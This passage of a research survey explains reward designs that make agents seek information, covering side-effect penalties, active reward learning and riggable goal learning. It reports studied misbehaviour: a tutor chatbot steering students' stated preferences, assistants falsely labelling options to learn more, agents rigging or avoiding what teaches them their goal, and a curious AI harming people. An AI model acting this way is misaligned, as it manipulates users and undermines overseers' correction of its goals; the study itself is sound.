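Lidayan and colleagues mention information gain as a natural fit for the second result, with the agent's certainty as the potential. But certainty can fall, as it did when the agent drew a black ball from the urn. A designer would need a potential that can't fall, such as the highest certainty the agent has reached so far. This would also reward certainty the agent gained by mistake.

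Both results keep the bonus from interfering with the task, but neither makes exploration safe. An agent that tries more actions while learning is also more likely to take a dangerous one.

### Penalising lost options

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) adds a reward for the tasks the agent could still do afterwards, to discourage damage that the task reward doesn't account for. If the agent breaks a vase, it can no longer do any task that needs the vase, so it loses the reward for those tasks. The designer doesn't have to list everything the agent should leave alone.

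The agent gets credit of γⁿ for a future task that would take n steps. This creates a new problem, because the agent may stop other people from using things up. In a simulated sushi restaurant, an agent with this reward took a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it, so that future tasks involving the dish would remain possible.

To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent's situation with what would have happened if it had done nothing. In a deterministic environment, the agent receives the smaller of the credits for these two situations. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a task would have taken three steps if the agent had done nothing, which gives a credit of 0.73. If the agent's actions make the task take five steps, the credit drops to 0.59, and if they make it impossible, the credit is zero. If they shorten the task to one step, the credit stays at 0.73, so the agent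 gains nothing by interfering.

The table gives the average number of times per episode that trained agents interfered with the sushi or caused a side effect. The other environments contain a vase on the shortest path, a box that the agent has to push aside, and puzzles with two or three boxes that can get stuck if the agent pushes them against walls.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | One box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
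|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not feasible |
| Future tasks, compared with doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not feasible |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

A reward for being able to return to the start worked only in the vase environment. In the box environments, the task itself required irreversible actions, so the agent lost that reward whatever it did and had no incentive to avoid further damage. Calculating the future-task reward exactly prevented every side effect, but the calculation ran out of memory with three boxes. The neural network could handle all the environments, though less reliably.

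The comparison with doing nothing has to start at the beginning of the task. Suppose the agent opens a door to go to a shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. If the software restarts the comparison at every step, once the door is open the broken vase counts as what would have happened anyway, so the agent has no reason to close the door. Designers also have to decide what "doing nothing" means, which may be unclear for a machine that is already in motion.

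These figures come from the last 1,000 episodes, after the agents had stopped exploring. Most of the agents had trained for at least 50,000 episodes and began by acting completely at random, so they broke many vases before learning to avoid them. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish side effects, the problem they study, from safe exploration, which concerns harm during training. An information-seeking agent that keeps learning after deployment needs safeguards against both side effects and harm while it learns.

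### Whether a curious AI would protect people

Elon Musk has proposed that curiosity could make a powerful AI safe. He made the argument at a Twitter audio event for his company xAI, which the forum thread *Elon Musk Announces xAI* dates to 14 July 2023. He said the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking" (Fortune, 2023), because a superintelligence would find humanity "much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023, in a separate report).

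Musk still seems to believe that a maximally curious AI is the safest kind. The News International's *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won't save humanity* describes a video circulating in early 2026 in which he says so again. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger thezvi argues that Musk no longer seems very concerned about whether humans survive, as long as AIs are conscious and intelligent, but this is a critic's interpretation.

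Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) quotes more of Musk's reasoning. He prefers curiosity to programmed morality because someone would have to decide whose morality to use, and because he worries that an AI taught one set of values could easily flip to the opposite. The mathematics of information gain also gives some support to the argument that a curious AI would preserve people because they are interesting. People are harder to predict than rocks, so an agent can learn more from them, and if it destroyed them it would lose the chance to learn whatever it had not yet learned.

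An information reward doesn't depend on how the agent gets its information. Suppose an agent could learn one bit about how a town copes with hunger by watching, and four bits by cutting off the food supply. If it were rewarded only for information, it would cut off the food. Astral Codex Ten makes the same point with fruit flies, which rarely benefit from scientists' interest in them. A curious AI might make half of humanity suffer as a control group, or dissect a few thousand people and simulate the rest. If Anyone Builds It's *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* argues similarly that happy, healthy and free people are not an efficient way to produce truths.

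The agent might also lose interest. Inq explores less and less because it has only a finite amount to learn, and the same would apply to an agent studying people. A defender of Musk's proposal could answer that people keep producing new ideas, so there will always be more to learn. That would give the agent a reason to keep some source of new ideas, but the source might not be people. Astral Codex Ten asks what would happen if the AI found intelligent lizard-people more interesting.

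Training might also produce something that only resembles curiosity. Astral Codex Ten imagines an AI that sends probes to distant moons and passes every test, but whose actual goal is to know the position of every atom in the solar system. With enough power, it could achieve this by emptying the solar system. In terms of the urn example, training would have produced a certainty-seeking agent that looked like an information-seeking one until it had the power to tip out the balls.

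No experiment has tested either side's claims about a superintelligence. But the objection to the reward doesn't depend on predicting what such an AI would find interesting, because the formula for information gain doesn't include people's welfare. If a designer adds a penalty for harm, people's safety depends on that penalty and its weight relative to each bit of information.

A designer could instead build an AI that seeks information only as a means to an end, like the urn agent rewarded only for its guess. Such an AI would investigate people only when doing so helped with its task, so their safety would depend on the task.

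Astral Codex Ten considers understanding the universe an admirable goal for an AI, but not enough to make one safe. It recommends first building an AI that follows orders. Its owner could then tell it to be as curious as possible, and to stop if it started dissecting people. An AI with curiosity as its only goal would have no reason to obey the order to stop.

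## Choosing which questions to ask people

An agent that works for someone has to find out what that person wants, and asking her is usually easier and safer than trial and error. In active reward learning, the agent chooses its own questions. It starts with several candidate reward models, each a possible description of what the person values, and gives each a probability. It scores the possible questions, asks the one with the highest score, and uses the answer to update the probabilities with Bayes' rule. It repeats this until no remaining question is worth asking, then acts on what it has learned.

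### Bits and decisions

Suppose a household robot is preparing for a dinner guest and has already wrapped a present. By the robot's estimate, the guest is equally likely to prefer red or blue paper and has a 10% chance of being allergic to the main dish. Serving the dish is worth 10 points if the guest is not allergic and −100 if they are, and leaving it out is worth 0.

If the robot scores questions by information gain, it asks about the wrapping paper, because that answer provides one bit of information and the answer about the allergy provides only 0.47 bits. But the present is already wrapped, so knowing the guest's favourite colour doesn't change what the robot does.

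The value of information gives the opposite ranking. If the robot doesn't ask about the allergy, serving the dish would earn −1 points on average (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100), so the robot doesn't serve it and gets 0. If it asks, it can serve the dish in the 90% of cases where that is safe, and earns 9 points on average.

| Question | Information gain | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite paper, 50/50 | 1 bit | 0 points |
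| Allergy, 50% likely | 1 bit | 5 points |
| Allergy, 10% likely | 0.47 bits | 9 points |
| Allergy, 1% likely | 0.08 bits | 1 point |

Asking about an allergy is worth more when the chance of one is 10% than when it is 50%, even though the answer carries less information, because the answer is more likely to let the robot serve the dish. At 1%, the robot would serve the dish without asking, so the question only helps in the rare case where the person is allergic.

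Designers who use neural networks often train several reward models and score a question by how much the models' predictions disagree. If one model in ten confidently predicts an allergy and the other nine confidently predict none, the models diverge from their combined prediction by an average of 0.47 bits. This equals the information gain, so the robot would still ask about the paper. If all ten models made the same mistake and predicted no allergy, the question would score zero, and its value of information would also be zero if the robot calculated it from the same models.

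The value of information is also much harder to calculate. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, consider it the ideal score but intractable in realistic settings. The agent would have to work out its best policy after every possible answer and predict how well each policy would do in places the agent may never have seen. Most systems therefore use a substitute such as information gain or disagreement, and can waste questions on things like wrapping paper.

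### Questions people can answer

The calculations so far assume that the guest knows the answer. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, consider a robot learning how fast its owner wants it to reach for a plate. The robot treats every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely, and learns by showing her two movements and asking which she prefers. A choice between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second would divide the possibilities in half, but she can hardly tell the two apart. Offering 2 and 8 instead would still divide them at 5, and most people could answer.

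Information gain takes this into account if the robot has a realistic model of how people answer:

score = H[answer] − average over reward models of H[answer | reward model]

This is the BALD formula with a person's answer in place of a label. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what she will say, and the second is how unsure she would be about her own answer. Suppose the robot considers both answers equally likely. If the options are so similar that she picks the one she prefers only 60% of the time, her answer gives the robot 0.03 bits of information. If she picks it 95% of the time, her answer gives 0.71 bits, about 25 times as much.

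A popular method at the time, called volume removal, in effect left out the second term. It scored questions by how many reward models the answer would rule out, regardless of whether the person could answer reliably. Bıyık and colleagues prove that no question scores higher under this method than showing someone the same movement twice. The method had worked in practice only because the software usually failed to find the highest-scoring question.

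Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal in simulated driving and ball-tossing tasks with 15 people, and in a task with a real robot arm with 12 people. Each participant answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced which question. Participants found the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, volume removal also produced significantly more pairs that people could not tell apart, and participants preferred the behaviour the robot learned through information gain. The groups were small, and the result depends on the robot's model of how people choose, which the researchers name as the method's main limitation.

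### When to stop asking

Even easy questions take time to answer. Bıyık and colleagues score each question by its information gain minus a penalty, which can reflect how long the question takes to answer or how many similar questions the person has already seen. The agent stops when even the best question has a negative score. They prove that this rule is optimal for an agent that maximises information gain minus penalties. Answers overlap in what they reveal, so a question that isn't worth asking now will not, on average, become worth asking later.

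But the designer has to set this penalty in bits. If the penalty is half a bit per question, the dinner robot asks about the paper but never about the allergy, because the allergy question would yield less than half a bit of information on average.

Measuring both costs and benefits in points solves this problem, but then the simple stopping rule can fail. In the urn example, one draw was worth nothing and two were worth 0.072 points, so an agent that considered one draw at a time would never start. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) describes the same difficulty for an agent that sees its reward only when it accepts a penalty for looking. One more observation rarely changes which option seems best, so an agent that considers only the next step stops looking too early.

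Their alternative rule estimates how many observations in a row it would take to change the agent's mind. The agent keeps asking as long as the total cost of those observations is small enough compared with what it expects to lose by committing to the option it currently favours. In tests lasting 10,000 rounds, this rule never quite beat the best of the other methods, but its performance varied less with the cost of a question.

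Krueger and colleagues also show that an agent choosing repeatedly among options with fixed average payoffs should ask early and then stop for good, because it has less and less time left to use the answers. It should also never use a query on something it can't avoid. For example, every game of chess starts from the same position, so finding out how much someone likes that position can't improve the agent's moves.

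Being penalised for each question can increase an agent's losses even when it asks sensibly. In the hardest cases, its total loss over n rounds grows in proportion to n^(2/3), compared with √n for an agent that sees every reward without a penalty. If the constant of proportionality were 1 for both, the losses after 10,000 rounds would be about 464 and 100.

### Questions in the form of actions

An agent can also learn about people by doing something and watching how they react. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, applied this idea to a simulated self-driving car that needed to know whether a nearby driver was paying attention. The car's reward was:

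reward = fall in uncertainty about the driver + λ × ordinary driving reward

The car had a model of how an attentive driver and a distracted driver would respond to its movements. The researchers fitted the attentive model to recorded driving, and made the distracted one by putting less weight on avoiding collisions. The car then looked for manoeuvres that the two drivers would respond to differently. It edged into the other driver's lane, braked in front of her, or crept into an intersection, though nobody had programmed these tactics.

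Eight people aged 21 to 26 drove in the test with a steering wheel and pedals. Each drove attentively in some runs and while playing a phone game in others. They encountered both the probing car and a passive one that avoided collisions and drew conclusions from what it happened to see. Averaged over both cars, the software's estimated probability that a driver was attentive was 66% for attentive drivers and 34% for distracted ones. The probing car was significantly more accurate than the passive car for both kinds of driver, but all these results come from repeated measurements of the same eight people in a simple two-dimensional simulator.

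Testing a driver this way is most dangerous when she is distracted, because braking in front of her can cause a crash if she doesn't react. The second term in the reward gave the car some protection. When the car detected a distracted driver, it returned to its own lane, braked less, or backed out of the intersection. That protection depends on the size of λ and on the car recognising the danger in time.

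Sadigh and colleagues note that a defensive driver might become more aggressive in response to being probed. The car would then have changed the behaviour it was trying to measure, like the agent that refilled the urn. They did not test whether drivers would accept being probed, and the driver, unlike the dinner guest, can't decline to answer.

### Hiding information to get a more useful answer

An assistant can learn more from someone's choices by changing what she thinks her options are. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies assistants that fully share a person's goals but don't know all of them. The paper defines an action as interfering if another available action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but give the person more information.

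In one of their examples, a woman is choosing a computer for a job. Both machines on offer are built around general-purpose processors (CPUs), each from a different manufacturer. She has a weak preference between the manufacturers and a strong one between CPU machines and machines built around graphics processors (GPUs). The assistant knows neither preference, and will later have to choose between a CPU and a GPU machine for her.

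Suppose she values the right manufacturer at 1 point and the right kind of machine at 10. If the assistant shows her the true options, she picks her favourite manufacturer and gets 1 point. The assistant must then guess which kind of machine she wants, which is worth 5 points on average, for a total of 6. If the assistant falsely labels one machine as a GPU machine, she chooses by the label and gets her favourite manufacturer only half the time, which is worth 0.5 points on average. But the assistant now knows which kind she prefers, so its later choice is worth 10 points, for a total of 10.5.

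Her choice reveals one bit either way, but the false label makes that bit more useful. Scoring by value of information would therefore favour this behaviour rather than prevent it.

The incentive disappears if she uses her choice as a code, for example by picking the first machine to signal that she prefers GPUs. Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible, because she would have to agree on the code with the assistant beforehand and ignore her preference between the machines in front of her. More realistically, she could tell the assistant what she wants. They prove that if both sides can send each other unlimited messages, some optimal plan involves no interference, even if she takes what she sees at face value and always picks what she currently prefers. In this example, messages from the assistant alone are not enough, because she has the information the assistant lacks.

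The proof assumes that sending messages has no downside. But real questions take time, and Emmons and colleagues are interested in assistants that make so many decisions that asking about each would be a burden. A designer who penalises questions spares the person some interruptions, but also makes it more attractive for the assistant to learn about her by misleading her. The designer would therefore have to penalise or forbid interference as well.

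Emmons and colleagues identify two other reasons for a well-meaning assistant to hide information. One is that the assistant knows something it can't communicate. For example, if it can see which versions of a program will work on a user's computer but can't tell her, it can remove the incompatible versions from her list. This incentive disappears if the assistant can send her messages that she understands, or if it has no private information.

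The other is that people make mistakes. Suppose a person has to choose between two settings. The better one is equally likely to be worth one point or seven, and the worse one is worth nothing. A full manual gives the exact values, while a short summary only shows which setting is better. In the standard model of human error that Emmons and colleagues use, people choose more reliably when the difference in value is large. With the manual, a one-point difference leads to a mistake 27% of the time. With the summary, the person treats the better setting as worth four points and makes a mistake only 2% of the time. She averages 3.93 points with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, so the assistant has an incentive to withhold the exact values. Better communication would not remove this incentive, because neither side has any private information here.

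They also simulated a person choosing among five products while the assistant could hide some of what she would otherwise see. When the assistant knew nothing that she didn't, hiding anything made the results worse. The more private information it had, the more it helped to hide. When she chose almost at random, the best plan was to hide every product but one, which amounted to choosing for her.

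Emmons and colleagues describe the hiding as interference rather than deception because someone who knows the assistant's policy can account for it and still form well-calibrated beliefs. Most people don't know their assistant's policy in that much detail.

### Changing what people know by accident

An agent can also leave people misinformed without gaining anything from it. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) define the term as changes in people's knowledge or beliefs that aren't specified in the agent's goal. The agent might create false beliefs, leave people ignorant of something they used to know, or reveal something true that does harm. Asking a question can also reveal information. For example, asking a guest about her plans for Saturday might give away a surprise party.

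The experiments take place in a small simulated kitchen. A robot takes utensils and dishes from two cupboards, cooks a meal and leaves. A person then comes in who has not seen what the robot did and can't see inside closed cupboards. The robot's quickest plan is to put everything back in one cupboard. If it does, the person looks for the dishes in the wrong place and loses 7 points, and a less persistent person who checks only one cupboard never finds them.

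Klassen and colleagues gave the robot an extra reward at the end of its task, based on how well the person could expect to do afterwards, given what she had and had not observed. The robot then put everything back where it had found it, losing 4 points by doing so. In another test, it gave up 2 points to walk around a "wet floor" sign instead of knocking it over, which prevented a fall that would have lost the person 10 points. In a third, it closed a cupboard of expired food that would otherwise have made her ill, because she would have noticed the food and eaten it. A comparison robot that assumed she could see everything failed the last two tests.

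The researchers wrote the person's possible plans by hand, and the robot needed a probability for each. The extra reward also covers only beliefs that would make those plans go worse for her, so the robot would lose no reward by giving her a false belief that did not affect her task.

### A chatbot rewarded for working out its user

Language models can learn about people simply by talking to them. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, trained a chatbot tutor to find out how each student liked to learn. Another language model played the students, half of whom preferred stories and half hands-on activities. After each exchange, a separate classifier read the conversation and estimated the probability of each preference. The researchers added a bonus to the tutor's usual reward, calculated from these probabilities in one of several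 ways:

- **Accuracy gain** is the rise in the probability of the student's true preference. A variant uses the logarithm of the probability.
- **Accuracy level** is the probability of the true preference, minus one half, paid at every turn.
- **Information gain** is calculated in the usual way from the classifier's old and new probabilities.
- **Certainty** is how concentrated the probabilities are, whichever preference they favour.

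A large language model then compared each tutor's conversations with those of a tutor without a bonus. The table shows how often the model chose the tutor with the bonus, first for adapting to each kind of student and then for the general quality of the conversation.

| Bonus | Adapting to story lovers | Adapting to hands-on learners | Conversation quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gain | 94% | 56.5% | 40.25% |
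| Accuracy gain (logarithmic) | 94.5% | 53.5% | 57.5% |
| Accuracy level | 66.5% | 59.5% | 40.5% |
| Information gain | 66.5% | 81.5% | 33% |
| Certainty | 0.5% | 96% | 64.75% |

The tutor rewarded for certainty pushed everyone towards hands-on activities. In one conversation, a student asked for stories and games, and the tutor replied, "I actually prefer hands-on learning too", before proposing experiments. The student went along and soon claimed to learn best by doing things. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior". They attribute it to the tutor trying to make the classifier confident that the student belonged to one type, and partly to the main reward, which did not depend on the student's preference.

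A reviewer could easily have missed that the certainty-rewarded tutor had stopped adapting to students. Averaged over both kinds of student, it won 48% of the comparisons on adapting, which looks like no effect, and it had the best score for conversation quality. The problem is visible only in the separate results for each kind of student.

A different problem arose with the bonus for accuracy level, which made conversations grow longer during training. If the classifier is 90% sure of the true preference, this bonus is 0.4 per turn, or 4 over ten turns and 8 over twenty. The bonus for accuracy gain always adds up to the final accuracy minus the initial accuracy, so the tutor gets no extra reward for prolonging the conversation. This bonus has essentially the same form as the bonuses that cancel out in Lidayan and colleagues' work.

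The accuracy bonuses compare the classifier's estimate with the student's true preference, so they can distinguish a tutor that has understood a student from one that has steered her. Wan and colleagues knew the true preferences because they had assigned them to the simulated students. A company that trained a chatbot on conversations with real users would usually not have this information. It could still calculate certainty or information gain, but a chatbot can increase either by changing what users say about themselves.

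Every student in the study was a language model with one of two preferences, and the judge was also a language model. Real students may be less willing to go along with a tutor or answer its questions. Wan and colleagues leave privacy to future research.

### Asking about imagined situations

The self-driving car created a small risk to learn about drivers, and a reward-learning agent that explores so that it can ask about what it finds can fall into a trap. Reddy and colleagues avoid such risks by asking people about situations that have not happened. Their method, ReQueST, first trains a model of how the world responds to the agent's actions. It then uses the model to generate imaginary sequences of events, and a person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. The agent starts to act on the reward model only after that model has learned from these labels.

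ReQueST generates four kinds of sequence for a person to label: those on which several reward models disagree, those that differ as much as possible from what the person has already labelled, those with the highest predicted rewards, and those with the lowest. Sequences with high predicted rewards reveal mistakes that an agent would otherwise exploit, because the person can point out when the behaviour is actually bad. Sequences with low predicted rewards supply examples of danger, which are rare in ordinary data.

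The software generates each sequence by maximising:

score + λ × log probability of the sequence under the world model

If λ is zero, the person may not be able to understand the sequences. If λ is too high, the sequences resemble everyday events and reveal little about unusual cases.

In a simulated navigation task, ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state, and the resulting agent never entered one. Agents trained with the earlier methods in the comparison failed 75% of the time, because those methods had not learned to recognise any unsafe states. The users were also simulated, so the results don't show how well people judge imaginary events. Reddy and colleagues collected the data for the world model by having an agent act at random, which would be dangerous outside a simulator. They suggest using recordings of experts behaving safely instead.

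The assistant could also replace the false label on the computer with an openly hypothetical question, asking the woman which machine she would choose if one of them had GPUs. It would learn the same thing without misleading her. The question would still take some of her time, and hypothetical questions can't establish current facts, such as whether a driver is looking at her phone.

### Limits on what an agent may ask

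Wan and colleagues' second test, in which a chatbot recommends exercise, shows how many questions an agent can skip. Each simulated user has 20 attributes, including religion, political views and gender identity, but only five affect the recommendation. A chatbot rewarded for learning the whole profile would have a reason to ask about religion. A scripted adviser that asks only what it needs reached the right recommendation 88% of the time with two to five questions. If a user has an injury, for instance, the adviser only has to ask whether she prefers to be indoors or outdoors.

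A question can be relevant to the decision and still be unacceptable. The scripted adviser also asks some users whether they are comfortable with their finances, because its rules recommend a discounted gym membership to people with little money. A designer who considers that too intrusive has to exclude the question before the agent scores its options, since a high enough score could outweigh any fixed penalty. The rule also has to cover indirect ways of getting the same information. An agent forbidden to ask about income could ask for a postcode, and one forbidden to ask whether a driver is distracted could brake in front of her to see how she reacts.

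A reviewer can check for idle questions by recording what the agent would have done after each possible answer. The agent had no need to ask if it would have done the same thing every time and the answer would not have affected any later question or decision. To check for steering, someone other than the agent can ask users about their preferences before and after they use the agent, with a comparison group like the one suggested for recommenders. The reviewer should also record whom the agent asks, because an agent that has a choice may pick people whose answers give it an easier goal.

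## Preventing the agent from steering what it learns about its own goal

Designers usually train a reward model first and then train the agent on it, so the agent cannot seek out answers that make its goal easier. The problem arises when the agent pursues its goal while still learning what the goal is, because its actions then affect both how well it does and what counts as doing well. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) worked out when such an agent has an incentive to steer what it learns.

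### Goals that depend on whom the agent asks

The main example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and permanently adopts the answer as a goal. The two candidate reward functions, or rules that score whatever happens, are banker and doctor. The banker function gives 10 points and the doctor function gives 1, because in this example it is easier to succeed as a banker.

Armstrong and colleagues describe a learning process as a set of probabilities. For every complete history h of actions and observations, it gives the probability P(R | h) that reward function R is the goal. Each policy π makes some histories more likely than others, so it also produces an average goal:

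average goal under π = Σ P(h | π) × P(R | h) × R

The average is taken over all histories and all candidate reward functions, and is itself a reward function, such as half the banker function plus half the doctor function. A learning process is unriggable if every policy gives the same average from any point the agent could have reached, and riggable if some policy can shift it. Unriggability is therefore the equivalent, for goals, of conservation of expected evidence for beliefs.

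An uninfluenceable process meets a stricter condition:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

Here μ is a possible world, and P(R | μ) is a rule, set in advance, for which goal is right in that world. The agent's history matters only as evidence about which world it is in.

The child always learns in the same way, but the category depends on what the child knows about the parents beforehand.

| What the child knows | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Learning process |
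|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

If the parents agree, asking either one reveals a fact that was already settled. If the child knows that they disagree and how, choosing which parent to ask means choosing a career. The middle case is harder to classify because the child can't shift the odds, but in one of the four possible worlds the mother would say banker and the father doctor. An uninfluenceable process would need a single rule for that world, and none fits, because the mother's answer makes banker certain and the father's makes doctor certain.

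### Manipulation that leaves the average unchanged

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides which side an agent will play in a chess game. If the coin lands heads, the agent plays white and its goal is for white to win, and if it lands tails, the agent plays black and its goal is for black to win. Before the toss, the agent can take an action that swaps the goals but not the sides.

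The agent's goal has a 50% chance of being a win for white whether or not the agent swaps, so the process is unriggable. But the agent still swaps, because it then only has to lose, which is much easier than winning.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, had already found that keeping the average odds of each value fixed does not stop an agent from steering what it learns. In the paper's example, an agent is undecided between two values, baking cakes and causing deaths. It can produce three of whichever is easier or one of the other, and will find out which is easier before it acts. With its values split evenly, it expects to make three of the easier thing and score 1.5. If a reliable source tells it that the right value is the harder one, it will make one of that and score 1. It therefore avoids the source, even though hearing the message would leave the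 odds between cake and death at 50/50.

An agent passes Armstrong's stricter test if, for any fact, its actions do not change the expected probability of a goal given that fact. The chess agent fails because, given that the coin lands heads, swapping changes the goal from a white win to a black win. The child in the middle row of the table fails in the same way when we take both parents' answers as given. Armstrong warns that the test may be too strict to be useful and that designers may have to limit which facts it covers.

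Armstrong and colleagues later proved that any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average goals, provided the set of possible worlds is large enough. The counterpart leads to the same behaviour, and it may assign goals that nobody proposed. For the child with independent parents, the counterpart's goal in the world where both would say banker is one and a half times the banker function minus half the doctor function. A designer therefore has to check both that the agent can't influence the rule linking worlds to goals and that the rule makes sense.

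### Losing out under every goal

A riggable process can lead an agent to choose an action that is worse under every goal it is considering. Suppose the mother will say banker, the father will say doctor, and asking the mother now carries a penalty of one point. The child would get 10 − 1 = 9 from the banker function by asking the mother, and 1 from the doctor function by asking the father, so it asks the mother. Yet asking the father would have scored higher under both functions, with 10 rather than 9 under the banker function and 1 rather than 0 under the doctor function.

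Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that an agent that plans perfectly never does this if its learning process is unriggable. A process is riggable if and only if someone could replace its candidate reward functions with others, without changing how they are mixed, so that the best policy sacrifices reward with certainty. A riggable process may therefore cause no such loss with its present reward functions, but the way it learns doesn't prevent the loss if those functions change.

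### Pointless questions and questions not asked

Armstrong and colleagues turned the parent example into a grid of twelve squares. Money lies directly north of the agent's starting square and is worth 10 points under the banker function. A stethoscope lies to the south and is worth 1 point under the doctor function. The father is one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. The agent loses 0.1 points with every step, and the first parent it reaches decides its goal. If it reaches neither, its goal remains half banker and half doctor.

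They trained a standard agent and a comparison agent whose goal was whatever the mother would say if asked. They scored both agents using the mother's answer as the correct goal. The table shows what the best policies earn.

| Parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Score by its own reckoning | True score | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
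| Both doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent knows what the mother will say but walks over to ask her anyway, because its goal changes only once it has heard the answer. The comparison agent goes straight to the money.

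In the second row, the standard agent can predict that either parent would tell it to be a doctor. As long as it doesn't ask, half of its goal is still to be a banker, so taking the money earns it 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Asking the father and fetching the stethoscope would earn it only 0.7. So it avoids asking and takes the money, which is worthless to a doctor.

The agent in the third row favours neither career but can still get its goal wrong. It asks the father because he is nearer. His answer differs from the mother's half the time, and when they differ, the agent scores −0.3 by her standard, which lowers its average to 2.45.

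These were tiny worlds with a learning rule chosen to show the problem, so the scores don't indicate how often it would arise elsewhere. But each agent had found the best policy for the learning process it was given, so its behaviour was not a malfunction.

### Paying for certainty about the goal

We can work out the effect of a bonus for information from Armstrong and colleagues' figures, although they did not give their agents one. Suppose the designer adds b points for each bit of uncertainty the agent loses about its goal. The first answer removes one bit, so asking either parent earns a bonus of b points.

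| Parents' answers | Ask nobody | Ask the father | Ask the mother |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both doctor | 4.9 | 0.7 + b | 0.5 + b |
| Mother banker, father doctor | 4.9 | 0.7 + b | 9.5 + b |
| Mother doctor, father banker | 4.9 | 9.7 + b | 0.5 + b |

When both parents would say "doctor", the agent starts asking once b exceeds 4.2 (4.9 − 0.7). Its true score then rises from −0.1 to 0.7, so the bonus helps.

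When the parents disagree, asking either one earns the agent the same b, so whatever the value of b, the agent still asks whichever parent will say banker. In the last row, the agent asks the father, takes the money, and scores −0.3 by the mother's standard.

In all three rows, the agent also earns the bonus for a full bit by asking for an answer it could already predict. Asking makes its goal certain but teaches it nothing about its parents. If the designer instead rewarded information about the parents, the agent in the first row would earn nothing by asking and would go back to taking the money. Neither bonus fixes the underlying fault, which is that the agent can know what its goal will be without that knowledge affecting its goal.

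Rewarding an agent for certainty can also discourage it from asking questions. Armstrong's earlier paper suggests that designers might want an agent to seek out its own values, but warns that it would then come to "fear" learning some things. For example, it might avoid someone likely to contradict what others have told it. Like the black ball in the urn example, an objection that lowers the agent's confidence in its goal from 90% to 50% loses it 0.53 bits, or 0.53b points. A consistent Bayesian that expected the objection would already have allowed for it, so the agent has this fear only if its goal doesn't change until the objection is spoken, as with the child.

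### Finding out whether an agent can steer

In a simulator, a reviewer can test for rigging by making the agent follow several very different policies, such as asking only one person, asking everyone or asking nobody. Each policy should face the same mix of simulated people over many runs. If the average goal the agent has learned by the end differs between policies by more than chance would explain, the learning process is riggable.

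To catch cases like the chess game, the reviewer also has to replay the same world under different policies, keeping every person's answers and every coin toss the same. If two policies make the agent certain of opposite goals in the same world, the agent can influence what it learns. One policy may also leave the agent less sure of its goal than another, but this may be because the agent gathered less evidence.

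Other possible signs that a trained agent is steering what it learns about its goal are that it asks questions whose answers it already predicts with near certainty, or stops asking just as the answers become likely to favour a harder goal.

### Using the answer people would have given

The comparison agent in the grid shows the remedy that Armstrong and colleagues propose, which they explain with three instructions about an envelope. If an agent is told to maximise the reward written in the envelope an hour ago, it can't influence its goal. If the instruction refers to whatever will be written there an hour from now, the agent can write its own reward. The third instruction, which illustrates the remedy, refers to what would have been written there in an hour's time if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write in the envelope, but it can't learn from this what would otherwise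 have been there.

The same idea can make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designer picks a default policy, and the goal in each world becomes the one the agent would have learned by following that policy:

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | default policy, μ) × P(R | h)

In the grid, the default policy is to walk east to the mother. The agent doesn't have to follow this policy, but it has to work out what the policy would have led to. If it can already predict the mother's answer, it acts on the prediction. Otherwise, it goes and asks her.

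The designer has to choose the default policy in advance, and that choice decides whose answer counts. A default of walking west would have made the father's answer the correct one. The designer also has to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely enough that the agent can't satisfy them in some unintended way. Armstrong and colleagues consider writing these definitions a hard problem and do not solve it.

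Armstrong and colleagues also admit that a learning process that people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable". This is a serious limitation, because people often discover what is wrong with a goal only after they see an agent pursue it. They suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to specify and change.

### Making the agent indifferent to a change of goal

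Armstrong's 2015 paper offers a method that does allow people to change the goal later. When they switch the agent from utility function u to utility function v, the software adjusts the agent's score to compensate:

new utility = v − expected v if the switch happens + expected u if it does not

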